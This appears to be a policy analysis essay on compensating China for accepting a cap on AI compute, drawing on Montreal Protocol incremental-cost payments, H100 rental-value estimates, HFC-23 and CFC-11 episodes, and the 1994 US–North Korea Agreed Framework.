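McGuire sees three ways to bring China to a serious agreement: loosen the chip controls and hope for good faith, tighten them until the American lead is very large, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He favors the second, alongside a dialogue confined to safety, and estimates that it could extend the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then see even modest limits on American AI as a gain, and would keep its promises for fear that superior American models would detect cheating.

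Some evidence supports his low opinion of China's present willingness to negotiate. At the only government dialogue on AI safety under Biden, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists blame arms control concessions for part of the Soviet decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a similar exchange in Beijing, where an American columnist brought up nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow and a Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

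This is a good argument against paying in chips and hoping it works, but a weaker one against paying in general, because none of McGuire's three options involves paying with anything but chips. The 2024 episode could even encourage a negotiator, since it shows what China wants.

The pressure McGuire recommends is also not a threat in Baldwin's sense, which requires a condition. The United States would tighten the controls whatever China did and keep them out of the talks. Signing a safety agreement would therefore bring China no relief from the controls, and China would sign only out of fear of American AI.

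Drezner's work on sanctions gives another reason to doubt that China would give in to pressure. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) models both the state imposing a sanction and its target as anticipating future disputes. In his book on sanctions, Drezner argues that states are keenest to sanction their adversaries, who are the least likely to give in because they expect more conflicts to follow. China would have to assume that a concession on compute would count against it in the next dispute. This applies to a conditional threat of throttling as much as to McGuire's campaign. McGuire could answer that the controls have never been properly tested because they still have so many loopholes.

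A very large American lead might also frighten Beijing away from negotiating. Bauschard suggests that China could see it as a reason to disrupt the American effort before the advantage becomes durable.

### Would Beijing believe the promise?

Drezner expects democracies to make more believable promises than other states, because their leaders risk losing support at home if they break one. But a president who cut off chip sales to China would be more likely to win praise in Congress than to lose votes, so breaking this promise might not weaken support at home. Some prominent Americans also want to keep export controls indefinitely, which gives Beijing another reason to assign a low probability to delivery.

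The Center for American Progress argues that talks need mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. This holds for the limits themselves, since both governments would lose from an uncontrolled AI. But a shared fear of rogue AI gives the United States no reason to keep paying the other government for accepting a smaller quota.

A government can make its word more credible by giving something up first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes this for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume development and try to slow China down only if that failed and China seemed determined to race. This order is nearly the reverse of McGuire's.

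The drawback is that a pause uses up the lead while the talks go on, and McGuire estimates that lead at only eight months. Bessent rejected the idea in September because, he said, China would not pause. After that month's summit, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) concluded that neither government intended to slow down.

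### What paying does to the lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for guarding the American compute advantage. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs), which could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead with the help of American compute.

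Anthropic mainly argues that a compute advantage compounds. More chips allow more experiments, the experiments produce better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. If so, a shipment of chips erodes that advantage by a growing amount after delivery, and a negotiator who counted only the chips would underestimate the loss. Anthropic also expects a close race to make companies in both countries cut corners on safety, and thinks engagement with China works best from a position of large advantage.

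Both scenarios describe a world without a cap. Under an enforced cap, the danger would come mainly from chips that inspectors missed, and from what China could do with its improved stock if the agreement collapsed. These risks are smaller than the ones in the scenarios.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Export controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. These interests are a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, but McGuire, a former official, reaches much the same conclusion about the controls.

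Even a well-guarded lead allows only a limited slowdown. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On Anthropic's figures, that would be two years at most. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. If that is right, the United States will eventually need China's consent, and a larger lead could at best reduce what it has to offer in return.

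## How much compensation a smaller share would require

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is the obvious model for setting the size of such an offer. China and India stayed out at first, but after richer members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays the *incremental cost* of complying, meaning the extra cost compared with what the state would otherwise have spent, and doesn't try to estimate what a country's consent is worth.

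This would be attractive in a compute deal because accountants can check a cost, which they can't do with a government's no-deal value.

### How the Fund calculates a payment

*Article 10* of the treaty, as published by UNEP (the United Nations Environment Programme), sets the basic rule. Richer members must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, with money additional to their other aid. They contribute according to the scale that sets their United Nations dues. Because the costs must be "agreed", a cost counts only once the members have accepted it.

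UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* gives the kinds of cost that qualify. A chemical company can claim the cost of converting a plant or closing it early, including patents, new equipment and retraining. A company that uses the chemicals, such as a refrigerator maker, can claim the cost of adapting its production line. The Fund is supposed to choose the cheapest effective option, avoid paying for anything twice and take savings into account. It pays extra running costs only for a transition period.

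The Fund also does not pay to convert capacity that a company installed after a cut-off date. The date is 25 July 1995 for the first generation of chemicals and 21 September 2007 for HCFCs, the milder gases that replaced them. For HFCs, the generation after that, it is 1 January 2020 for most developing countries, including China. Without such dates, a company could build a factory just to be paid for converting it.

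Here is an invented project, a foam factory that switches from an HCFC to a flammable hydrocarbon gas:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment and fire protection | $900,000 |
| Patents and designs | $50,000 |
| Retraining and local trials | $50,000 |
| Dearer additives during a one-year transition | $80,000 |
| Saving on cheaper gas in the same year | −$30,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,050,000 |
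| A quarter of the capacity dates from after the cut-off | −$262,500 |
| Grant | $787,500 |

The Fund's Executive Committee would assess a grant of this size, as it does every project above $500,000. According to UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, seven members come from the developing countries and seven from the rest. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. Donors therefore can't cut a payment on their own, and recipients can't raise one. *Financing environmental policies in the South*, a study of the Fund, describes equal voting power as "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". Equal voting power would be harder to reproduce between two governments. With one vote each, they would deadlock in every dispute about a cost unless they accepted an arbitrator.

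### What China has received

China's HCFC plan is an example of how the Fund pays a large producer. In 2013 the Fund committed up to $385 million to end all industrial production of HCFCs in China by 2030, according to IISD (2013), a Canadian research institute. China agreed to retire both its working factories and its unused capacity. It also had to ensure that the plants did not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not control. By IISD's figures, the plan would prevent emissions equivalent to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which works out at less than five cents per tonne.

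The money comes in instalments. The first was $95 million, meant to help China freeze production in 2013 and cut it by 10% by 2015. According to UNEP (2013), the Fund checks progress before it awards more, and it deducts any interest China earns on money already received. The World Bank (2013) describes the grant as payment for verified annual reductions. This protects the payer well and gives the recipient a reason to continue, but the recipient still has to trust that the next instalment will follow. China can't approve it alone, because developing countries share seven seats on the Committee and only two are for Asia and the Pacific.

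A country compensated for the agreed cost can still face a large bill. The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) lists a total cost of $573 million, with the government contributing $432 million and outside funders covering the remaining quarter or so.

Since 1991, members have pledged $5.14 billion to the Fund. It has approved $4.49 billion and disbursed $3.90 billion for projects in 144 developing countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. China's $385 million for production came on top of $265 million for reducing the use of HCFCs (International Institute of Refrigeration, *China receives 265 million USD from the Multilateral Fund*). A 1999 agreement had already promised China $150 million for closing factories that made CFCs, the original ozone-destroying refrigerants. These three commitments total $800 million, or about 18%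 of the Fund's approved funding. China's true share is probably well above that, since it has had many other projects. Hou (2025), in *Nation leads in reducing ozone-depleting substances*, cites the Chinese environment ministry as saying that China achieved half of developing countries' total reductions by weight.

### One year without a million H100s

Suppose China agrees to do without one million H100-equivalents for a year. Epoch AI attributes roughly that many frontier chips to China, although it counts chips without adjusting for their speed.

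The rental price is the natural place to start, because it is what someone would pay to use the chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per hour for completed rentals on 16 October 2026. A year has 8,760 hours. If the chips do paid work 80% of the time, the lost rental value is

$$10^6 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.8 \times \$2.74 \approx \$19.2\ \text{billion}.$$

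China would also save money by not having the chips, and the incremental-cost method deducts savings.

- **Power.** An H100 draws up to 700 watts. With its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable allowance. A million chips would use 12.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1.0 billion at 8 cents each.
- **Hardware.** Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out chips, puts a single card at $25,000 to $35,000. Take $30,000, and add a guess of $15,000 for the card's share of the server, network and building. Over a five-year life, that is $9,000 per chip per year, or $9.0 billion for the million.

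The net loss is then

$$19.2 - 1.0 - 9.0 = \$9.2\ \text{billion per year}.$$

In a single year, this payment would be more than twice what the Multilateral Fund has disbursed in its whole existence.

The figure is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Net loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $9.2 billion |
| Advertised American rent of $3.53 | $14.8 billion |
| Chinese rent of about $2.36 | $6.6 billion |
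| Chips busy 60% of the time | $4.4 billion |
| Hardware lasts three years | $3.2 billion |
| Busy 60% of the time and lasts three years | −$1.6 billion |

The Chinese rent comes from Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*. The index, which converts several kinds of chip into H100-equivalents, stood at 16.535 yuan per hour on 20 November 2026. The table uses seven yuan to the dollar.

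In the last row, China gains by giving up a million chips. Chinese officials would not believe this result, but it follows from the method. In a competitive rental market, the price of an hour of chip use tends towards the cost of providing it, so subtracting the cost from the price leaves only the owner's profit, which can be small or negative. The calculation leaves out most of what users gain from the chips beyond the rent they pay.

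The loss rises to $18.2 billion a year if China gives up chips it already has, because their owners have already paid for the hardware and would save only on electricity. The Fund's list includes such losses under the early retirement of productive capacity. A freeze would avoid this cost because China would lose only chips it hasn't yet made or bought.

### No substitute for the chips

A refrigerator factory that gives up CFCs still makes refrigerators. It needs a different gas and some new machinery, but its costs eventually stabilize, so the Fund can pay for the conversion and then stop.

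A company that gives up half its chips can't switch to another technology that does the same job. Better algorithms would make up for some of the loss, but the Scher draft treaty would restrict algorithm research too. Access to foreign models could replace part of what the missing chips would have produced, like the imported substitutes whose cost the Fund's list covers. That would depend on the terms of access, and China would rely on its rival for something it could previously make itself.

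Without a substitute, the loss lasts as long as the cap does, so the payments cannot end after a transition. Ten years at $9.2 billion a year comes to $92 billion, and the United States would have to decide each year whether to pay.

### No firm price for the loss

Even the commercial price of compute is hard to establish. In August 2026, the American derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*, asking how it should oversee trading in contracts based on the price of compute. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026), the regulator sees a fragmented market in which buyers and sellers mostly set prices in private deals. It also doubts that units of compute are interchangeable in the way that barrels of oil are. An analyst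 at Shanghai Metals Market described similar problems in China, telling the company's November conference that hardware specifications were inconsistent and actual transaction prices opaque.

Spheron found H100s renting for $2.20 to $12.29 an hour, depending on the provider. At those rates, the gross value of the million chips would range from $15 billion to $86 billion. Much of the difference presumably reflects service and reliability, but a treaty would have to specify which price to use.

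Prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that the price of an H100-hour fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. If negotiators had fixed a payment at the earlier price, it would have been more than twice too high by March 2026. However, rents under some longer contracts rose over the winter of 2025–26, and chips for immediate rental were sold out from February. By capping chip production, the agreement would tend to push rents up further, and China could reasonably ask to be paid at the higher price.

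None of these prices includes the strategic value of compute, which has no market price. A company pays $2.74 for an hour of compute because of what it can earn in that hour. A government may also want the chips to design weapons, break into foreign networks or avoid depending on someone else.

One way to estimate the military loss is by what China would have to spend to make up for it by other means. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about $250 billion. If losing the chips meant raising that budget by 5% to pay for more conventional forces, it would cost about $12.5 billion a year, which is more than the net rental loss. But this method only works if more ships and missiles can make up for weaker AI, and it gives no figure if Chinese generals think they can't.

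### No agreed alternative future

The Fund usually knows what a factory produced before the project began, so it has a reasonable idea of what the owner would have done otherwise. A compute quota would mainly take away future growth, which depends partly on American policy.

Suppose that without an agreement, export controls would limit China to 300,000 of the million chips. Its annual net loss would then fall from $9.2 billion to $2.8 billion. American negotiators would probably argue for this lower figure. The Chinese side would reply that the United States caused the shortfall and shouldn't get a discount for it. This is the dispute over baselines from the last section, and here the two baselines differ by $6.4 billion a year in estimated losses.

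Comparing the deal with a different alternative future can also raise the figure. In the earlier table, a freeze left China with 10 units of compute and equal quotas gave it 55. If 10 units are a million H100-equivalents, the difference is 4.5 million, worth about $41 billion a year by the same method. China could demand compensation on that basis if it believed it was entitled to parity. But if it would not have reached parity without a deal, it loses status, and incremental cost is the wrong way to measure that loss.

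Uncertainty about Chinese production makes compensation even harder to set. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, so payments based on them would too. China would have an incentive to overstate its production capacity when seeking compensation and to understate its stock of chips when declaring what it holds. Inspectors could check the declared stock against the claimed capacity, which is one advantage of requiring claimants to prove their costs.

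A compute deal would need a cut-off date as well, probably one before the talks started, so that nobody could raise their claim by building more. The two sides would disagree about the date too, because China's chip industry is still growing and an early date would exclude its newest factories.

### Paying factories to make more waste

A payment can also be so generous that it increases what it is meant to reduce. This happened with HFC-23, an extremely powerful greenhouse gas that is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The money came from carbon markets under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, and not from the Multilateral Fund. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism let factories in developing countries earn credits for destroying the gas and sell them to buyers in rich countries.

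The rules treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €10 per credit, a factory earned €117,000 for destroying one tonne. If it produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant, the credits were worth about €3,500 per tonne of refrigerant.

In *Is the global carbon market working?*, Michael Wara (2007) calculated that refrigerant factories could earn almost twice as much from carbon credits as from selling the refrigerant. Buyers were on course to pay about €4.7 billion for reductions that would have cost less than €100 million to achieve. The Chinese government took 65% of the revenue that factories in China earned from these credits, so it also had a financial interest in the arrangement.

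The clearest evidence that factories responded to the incentive comes from Russian projects under a sister scheme. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, 2015) found that all of these projects raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

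Compensation based on the rental figures above would create the same problem for chips. An owner who retires an H100 loses about $19,200 a year in rent and saves about $1,000 in electricity. Compensating the owner for five years would cost $91,000, which is three times the price of a new card. If China received that for each chip it scrapped, it would be worth making chips just to scrap them. Negotiators could prevent this with a strict cut-off date and a fixed total payment, or by paying for compliance with the quota as a whole instead of for each chip.

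### Closed factories and CFC-11

The Multilateral Fund has had a failure of its own. China closed its declared CFC factories in 2007, well ahead of the treaty's 2010 deadline. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Yet countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006.

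*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Matthew Rigby and colleagues, 2019) then traced much of the rise to eastern China, using measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of how wind carries gases. Emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

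There is no good evidence that the central government planned any of this. It had been paid to close the large factories, and small illegal ones met the remaining demand. After the findings came out, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to about their earlier level.

The system recovered mainly because CFC-11 mixes into the air, where scientists abroad can measure it. Satellites and intelligence agencies may detect an unreported data centre's heat and heavy electricity use, but the site releases nothing into the air that shows what its chips are doing. Small illegal sites would be less of a worry if the treaty exempted small groups of chips. The more serious risk is that a government would take payment for closing its declared data centres while continuing a military programme it never declared.

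### Which side should pay

All of this assumes that the United States would be the one paying. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) raises the opposite possibility. It covers a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and prove what the chip was doing or block prohibited uses. In an appendix, it considers whether two rival powers would want to join an agreement based on such chips.

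Their model gives each side a value of 1 if both cooperate. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state that chooses to race can therefore expect

$$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W),$$

where $U(W)$ is the value of winning, $P(\text{doom})$ is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and $P(W)$ is the state's own chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie's example sets $U(W)$ at 1.5 and $P(\text{doom})$ at 0.1. Racing is then worth $1.35 \times P(W)$, and a state prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 74%.

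The same numbers can be applied to a leader and a laggard:

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 74% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.14 |

At 80%, the leader does slightly better by racing, while the laggard gains 0.73 from an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could then offer concessions to bring the leader in. They also note that the leader might join without concessions. For example, if the chance of catastrophe were 0.2 instead of 0.1, racing would be worth only 0.96 to the leader.

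Aarne and Petrie have a very equal agreement in mind, so China would already be making a large concession to the United States by accepting a 10 to 1 split of compute. In this model, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning should accept any share it values above 0.27, even without compensation.

That result depends heavily on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since most governments would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3, the laggard's value of racing rises from 0.27 to 0.49, so the smallest share it would accept also rises.

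The compensation required depends even more on what each government believes about its own chances of winning the race. If Chinese leaders think the race is even, racing is worth 0.68 to them, so they would need a payment to accept a small share worth 0.6. American officials who believe China has a 20% chance of winning would see no reason to offer it. If each government puts its own chance of winning at 80%, both will want to be paid even for an agreement with equal shares.

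## Whether the payer will deliver: the 1994 agreement with North Korea

Even if the two governments agreed on a sum, China would still have to judge whether the United States would pay it. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. A state's promise is weak if the state will later gain by breaking it and no court can stop it. A bargain can also create the problem by shifting power, because the side that gains power can then demand better terms.

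Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the standard account, asks why states fight when both would be better off settling. Part of its answer is that neither can rely on the other to keep to the settlement. According to Wikisum's summary, this problem is worse when states bargain over a source of military strength, because neither can credibly promise to use its gains only for peaceful purposes. Compute is a good example of such a source. Powell (2006) argued that Fearon's three kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism, a large and rapid change in the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war shortly before one state develops superintelligence.

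This can stop a deal, as in the earlier example with invented numbers. China signs for a package worth 45, but after some years under the quota, leaving would give it only 35. The United States can then cut the inducement from 15 to 6, and China will still stay because the reduced package is worth 36. China can foresee this before it signs, so it will refuse, because 36 is less than the 40 it expects from no deal. Both sides would have gained if the United States could have bound itself to pay in full.

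The United States tried a bargain with this structure in 1994. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium, a plant for extracting the plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing), and two much larger reactors under construction. *The Domestic Politics of Implementation* (Aoki, 2018) reports that North Korea told inspectors it had extracted about three ounces of plutonium in 1989, but that the inspectors' tests pointed to at least three rounds of reprocessing. In 1993 North Korea refused special inspections and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June 1994, and the two governments then began to negotiate.

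### What each side promised

Negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The table sets out its main exchange in chronological order, based on the text in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994).

| Timing | North Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze the reactors and reprocessing plant under inspection | |
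| Within three months | Reduce barriers to trade | Reduce barriers to trade and start oil deliveries |
| Every year until the first new reactor | Maintain the freeze | Arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil |
| Once a "significant portion" of the new reactors exists | Accept full inspections, including of past activity | Deliver the key nuclear parts afterwards |
| Target date of 2003 | Finish dismantling the old reactors | Arrange two light-water reactors of about 2,000 megawatts in total |
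| No date | Take steps to carry out a 1992 denuclearisation pledge | Exchange liaison offices, then ambassadors, and give formal assurances against nuclear attack |

Light-water reactors are the most common type of power reactor, and they are less convenient for making bombs than the graphite type at Yongbyon. North Korea had to make its most valuable concession within a month, but its most valuable reward was nine years away.

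The American promises were also loosely worded. The United States agreed to "make arrangements" for reactors by a "target date". In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, written to Kim Jong Il the day before the signing, Clinton (1994) pledged the full powers of the presidency to the project. If it fell through for reasons beyond North Korea's control, the United States would supply the reactors itself, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress".

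### Late oil and unfinished reactors

The administration expected resistance in Congress, so it did not submit the agreement as a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Republicans won both houses less than three weeks after the signing. In January 1995, the Defense Department used emergency funds to pay for the first 50,000 tons of oil. After that, the money had to come through the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium that the United States, Japan and South Korea founded in March 1995.

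Officials expected the oil to cost about $50 million a year. Aoki reports that they nevertheless decided in late 1994 to cap the American contribution at $30 million, because the agreement had drawn harsher criticism than they expected. They hoped other countries would cover the rest. Too few did, and KEDO went into debt. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) gives the deliveries:

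| Delivery year | Tons | Months taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,393 | 10 | $15.8 million |
| 1996 | 500,000 | 12 | $67.4 million |
| 1997 | 500,327 | 15 | $65.0 million |
| 1998 | 499,910 | 13 | $48.7 million |

The oil arrived in full, but unpredictably. In some months KEDO sent nothing, and in October 1996 it sent 103,500 tons, more than a fifth of the annual amount. North Korean ports couldn't unload that much quickly, so KEDO had to pay for the waiting ships. North Korea asked for a fixed schedule and in February 1999 got a provisional one, which still depended on the legislatures of the countries providing the money.

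In *Senate Hearing 105-652*, a U.S. senator asked how KEDO could owe $47 million when, as far as he could learn, Congress had approved everything the president had requested for oil. One explanation he considered was that the administration had asked for too little at the start. Aoki's account of the $30 million cap suggests that this explanation was right, and that fear of Congress caused much of the shortfall before Congress voted on anything.

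The reactors fell much further behind. South Korea agreed to pay about 70% of the estimated $4.6 billion and Japan about $1 billion, which left a gap of nearly $400 million that nobody filled. The supply contract was due in April 1995, but KEDO and North Korea didn't conclude it until December, after a dispute over whether to describe the reactors openly as South Korean. Workers were pouring concrete for the first reactor in August 2002, a year before the project's target completion date. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that most estimates put completion well beyond 2010.

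On trade, North Korea lifted its own restrictions early. The United States eased a few sanctions in January 1995, one day before the deadline, and made the rest depend on progress in other areas. It announced a wider easing in September 1999, citing progress in talks about missiles. North Korea could fairly complain that it had to make further concessions to get sanctions relief it had already earned under the 1994 agreement. The relief was not worth much, however. Trade between the two countries was $2.9 million in 2000, and the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* attributes the low figures more to North Korea's uncompetitive economy than to American restrictions.

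The liaison offices never opened, for which North Korea was at least partly responsible. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci told Aoki that Pyongyang feared an American office would be a base for spying. The formal assurance against nuclear attack never came either, although both governments issued friendly statements. (Security assurances as a type of inducement come up later.)

### The uranium dispute and the collapse

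A nuclear weapon can use highly enriched uranium instead of plutonium. In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme, which had probably begun in the late 1990s. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it obliged North Korea to "consistently take steps" to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which prohibited enrichment plants.

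The programme was at an early stage. Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, cites a CIA estimate of November 2002 that the plant was at least three years from operating. It might eventually supply two or more weapons a year. The agreement nevertheless fell apart within about three months:

- **3–5 October 2002.** The American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. By American accounts they first denied the programme and then admitted it.
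- **November 2002.** KEDO's board voted to stop the oil from December.
- **Late December 2002.** North Korea expelled the international inspectors.
- **10 January 2003.** It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- **January 2003.** It restarted the small reactor, according to Braun, Hecker and colleagues (2016), in *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework*.
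- **April 2003.** It claimed to have almost finished reprocessing its 8,000 stored fuel rods, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported.

KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003. The last eighty workers left the site in January 2006 (Brookings 2006), and KEDO terminated the project on 31 May.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The two larger reactors would have yielded about 275 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 weapons, according to Pollack. But North Korea would have had to finish them first. Arms Control Wonk's *50 MWe Reactor* (2022) reports that North Korea ran into bottlenecks when it tried to resume work on the 50-megawatt reactor after the agreement collapsed, and that in 2006 the director of the Yongbyon centre blamed the country's weak industry. Eight years of neglect may have made the job harder, so North Korea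 might still have finished the reactor without the freeze.

Critics of the agreement used a much lower figure for North Korea's own projects. *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* (Albright and Higgins, 2000) quotes a House Republican committee that said the promised light-water reactors could produce enough plutonium for 65 bombs a year, more than five times what North Korea's own projects could have supplied. That implies at most 13 bombs a year from those projects.

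A cautious estimate, assuming North Korea would never have finished its large reactors, is that the eight-year freeze kept it from obtaining about 13 or 14 weapons' worth of plutonium. The stored fuel rods held enough for perhaps five or six weapons, according to Alvarez (2020), who took part in the talks about them. The small reactor could make roughly one weapon's worth a year.

The United States contributed about $405 million to KEDO, or roughly $50 million for each year of the freeze. South Korea and Japan spent far more, mostly on reactors that never produced electricity. For comparison, Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, material for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. They stress that these estimates are very uncertain.

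### Who broke the bargain

George W. Bush said in March 2003, "The United States honored its side of the agreement. North Korea didn't." The best evidence for his claim is that North Korea apparently started looking for enrichment technology in the late 1990s, while it was receiving oil under the agreement. Bush had not yet taken office, so North Korea can't blame that decision on his later hostility. It also kept the programme secret. Pollack thinks North Korea may have wanted to make its own fuel for the promised reactors, which need low-enriched uranium, but it could have declared a plant for that purpose.

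Sigal argues that the United States reneged first, because it got the plutonium freeze, which it wanted most, at the beginning and then failed to reward North Korea for it. William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, told Aoki that the president had found a normal relationship too politically damaging. As late as 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell acknowledged that North Korea was keeping its commitments under the Agreed Framework. Some American officials wanted the agreement to fail. John Bolton, then at the State Department, later called the uranium intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

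Both accusations can be true, and the evidence supports much of each. North Korea kept the plutonium freeze but broke its pledge on enrichment. The United States delivered all the oil, though late, but it was many years behind on the reactors and never gave the formal assurance. North Korea may have planned to cheat from the start, or it may have wanted a reserve option because it doubted the reactors would come. A recipient that thought delivery unlikely would behave much like one that had always planned to cheat, so outsiders could hardly tell them apart. Aoki leaves open whether fuller American delivery would have ended the weapons programme.

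The freeze may also have been worth the aid given in return, whatever North Korea intended. In October 2002, North Korea had no nuclear weapons and less than a few kilograms of plutonium, according to the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, which argues that Bush should have corrected the agreement's deficiencies instead of abandoning it. This seems right about the plutonium, because the stored rods were available within months, whereas the uranium plant was years from working. By stopping the oil over the uranium program, the United States lost its means of restraining the plutonium program.

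Washington could have kept supplying oil in return for the plutonium freeze while withholding the reactors until North Korea answered its questions about uranium. Defenders of Bush's decision could reply that continued payments would have rewarded a violation and encouraged more. That is a serious objection to paying as if nothing had happened, but it doesn't rule out withholding only part of the payment.

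### Paying at the start, in instalments or at the end

A late reward is worth less to a recipient who doubts the payer. Suppose that a reward is worth 60 to the recipient and that each year there is a one in ten chance of politics in the paying country ending the arrangement for good. A reward due after nine years, the gap between 1994 and 2003, is then worth

$$60 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 23.$$

Other schedules give very different results:

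| Schedule | Expected worth to the recipient | Already paid if it quits after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at signing | 60 | 60 |
| Nine equal payments, one at the end of each year | 37 | 6.7 |
| Everything after nine years | 23 | 0 |
| Everything after eighteen years | 9 | 0 |

Paying early (front-loading) makes delivery more likely, but a recipient that already has the whole reward loses nothing by quitting the agreement. Paying late (back-loading) protects the payer but makes the offer much less attractive. Instalments are a reasonable compromise if each one is useful by itself. A shipload of oil meets that condition, but half a reactor is useless until the rest arrives.

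A late reward can still have a strong effect once it is close. The project never got as far as a nearly finished reactor, but 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) argues that one would have given negotiators real leverage, since Kim Jong Il could have seen it from his train and would have had to choose between electricity and weapons.

There was a good reason to deliver the reactors late. Light-water reactors also make plutonium, so supplying them could have eroded the limits the agreement set. North Korea therefore had to accept full inspections before it received the key nuclear parts, but this meant that every delay to the reactors also postponed the inspections. North Korea did not have to open undeclared sites until a significant portion of the first reactor was complete, so inspectors could not reach its enrichment work. A compute agreement would have the same weakness if it delayed inspections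 of undeclared data centres until China had received a distant reward.

For a compute quota, payments after each quarter of verified compliance would probably be better than one large reward at the end. The Iran nuclear deal, covered in the next section, released sanctions relief in stages. The United States could also put several years' money into a jointly controlled account before the freeze began. KEDO had a very small version of this, a $19 million fund from Japan that secured its loans.

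The size of the payments would make annual funding from Congress difficult to secure. The Clinton administration was afraid to ask for more than $30 million a year for the North Korea agreement. Renting a million H100s was estimated to cost $9.2 billion, about 300 times as much, and the money would go to a rival far more powerful than North Korea. Inducements that need no annual appropriation would avoid a yearly vote in Congress, although a later president could still withdraw many of them.

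### Routes around the freeze

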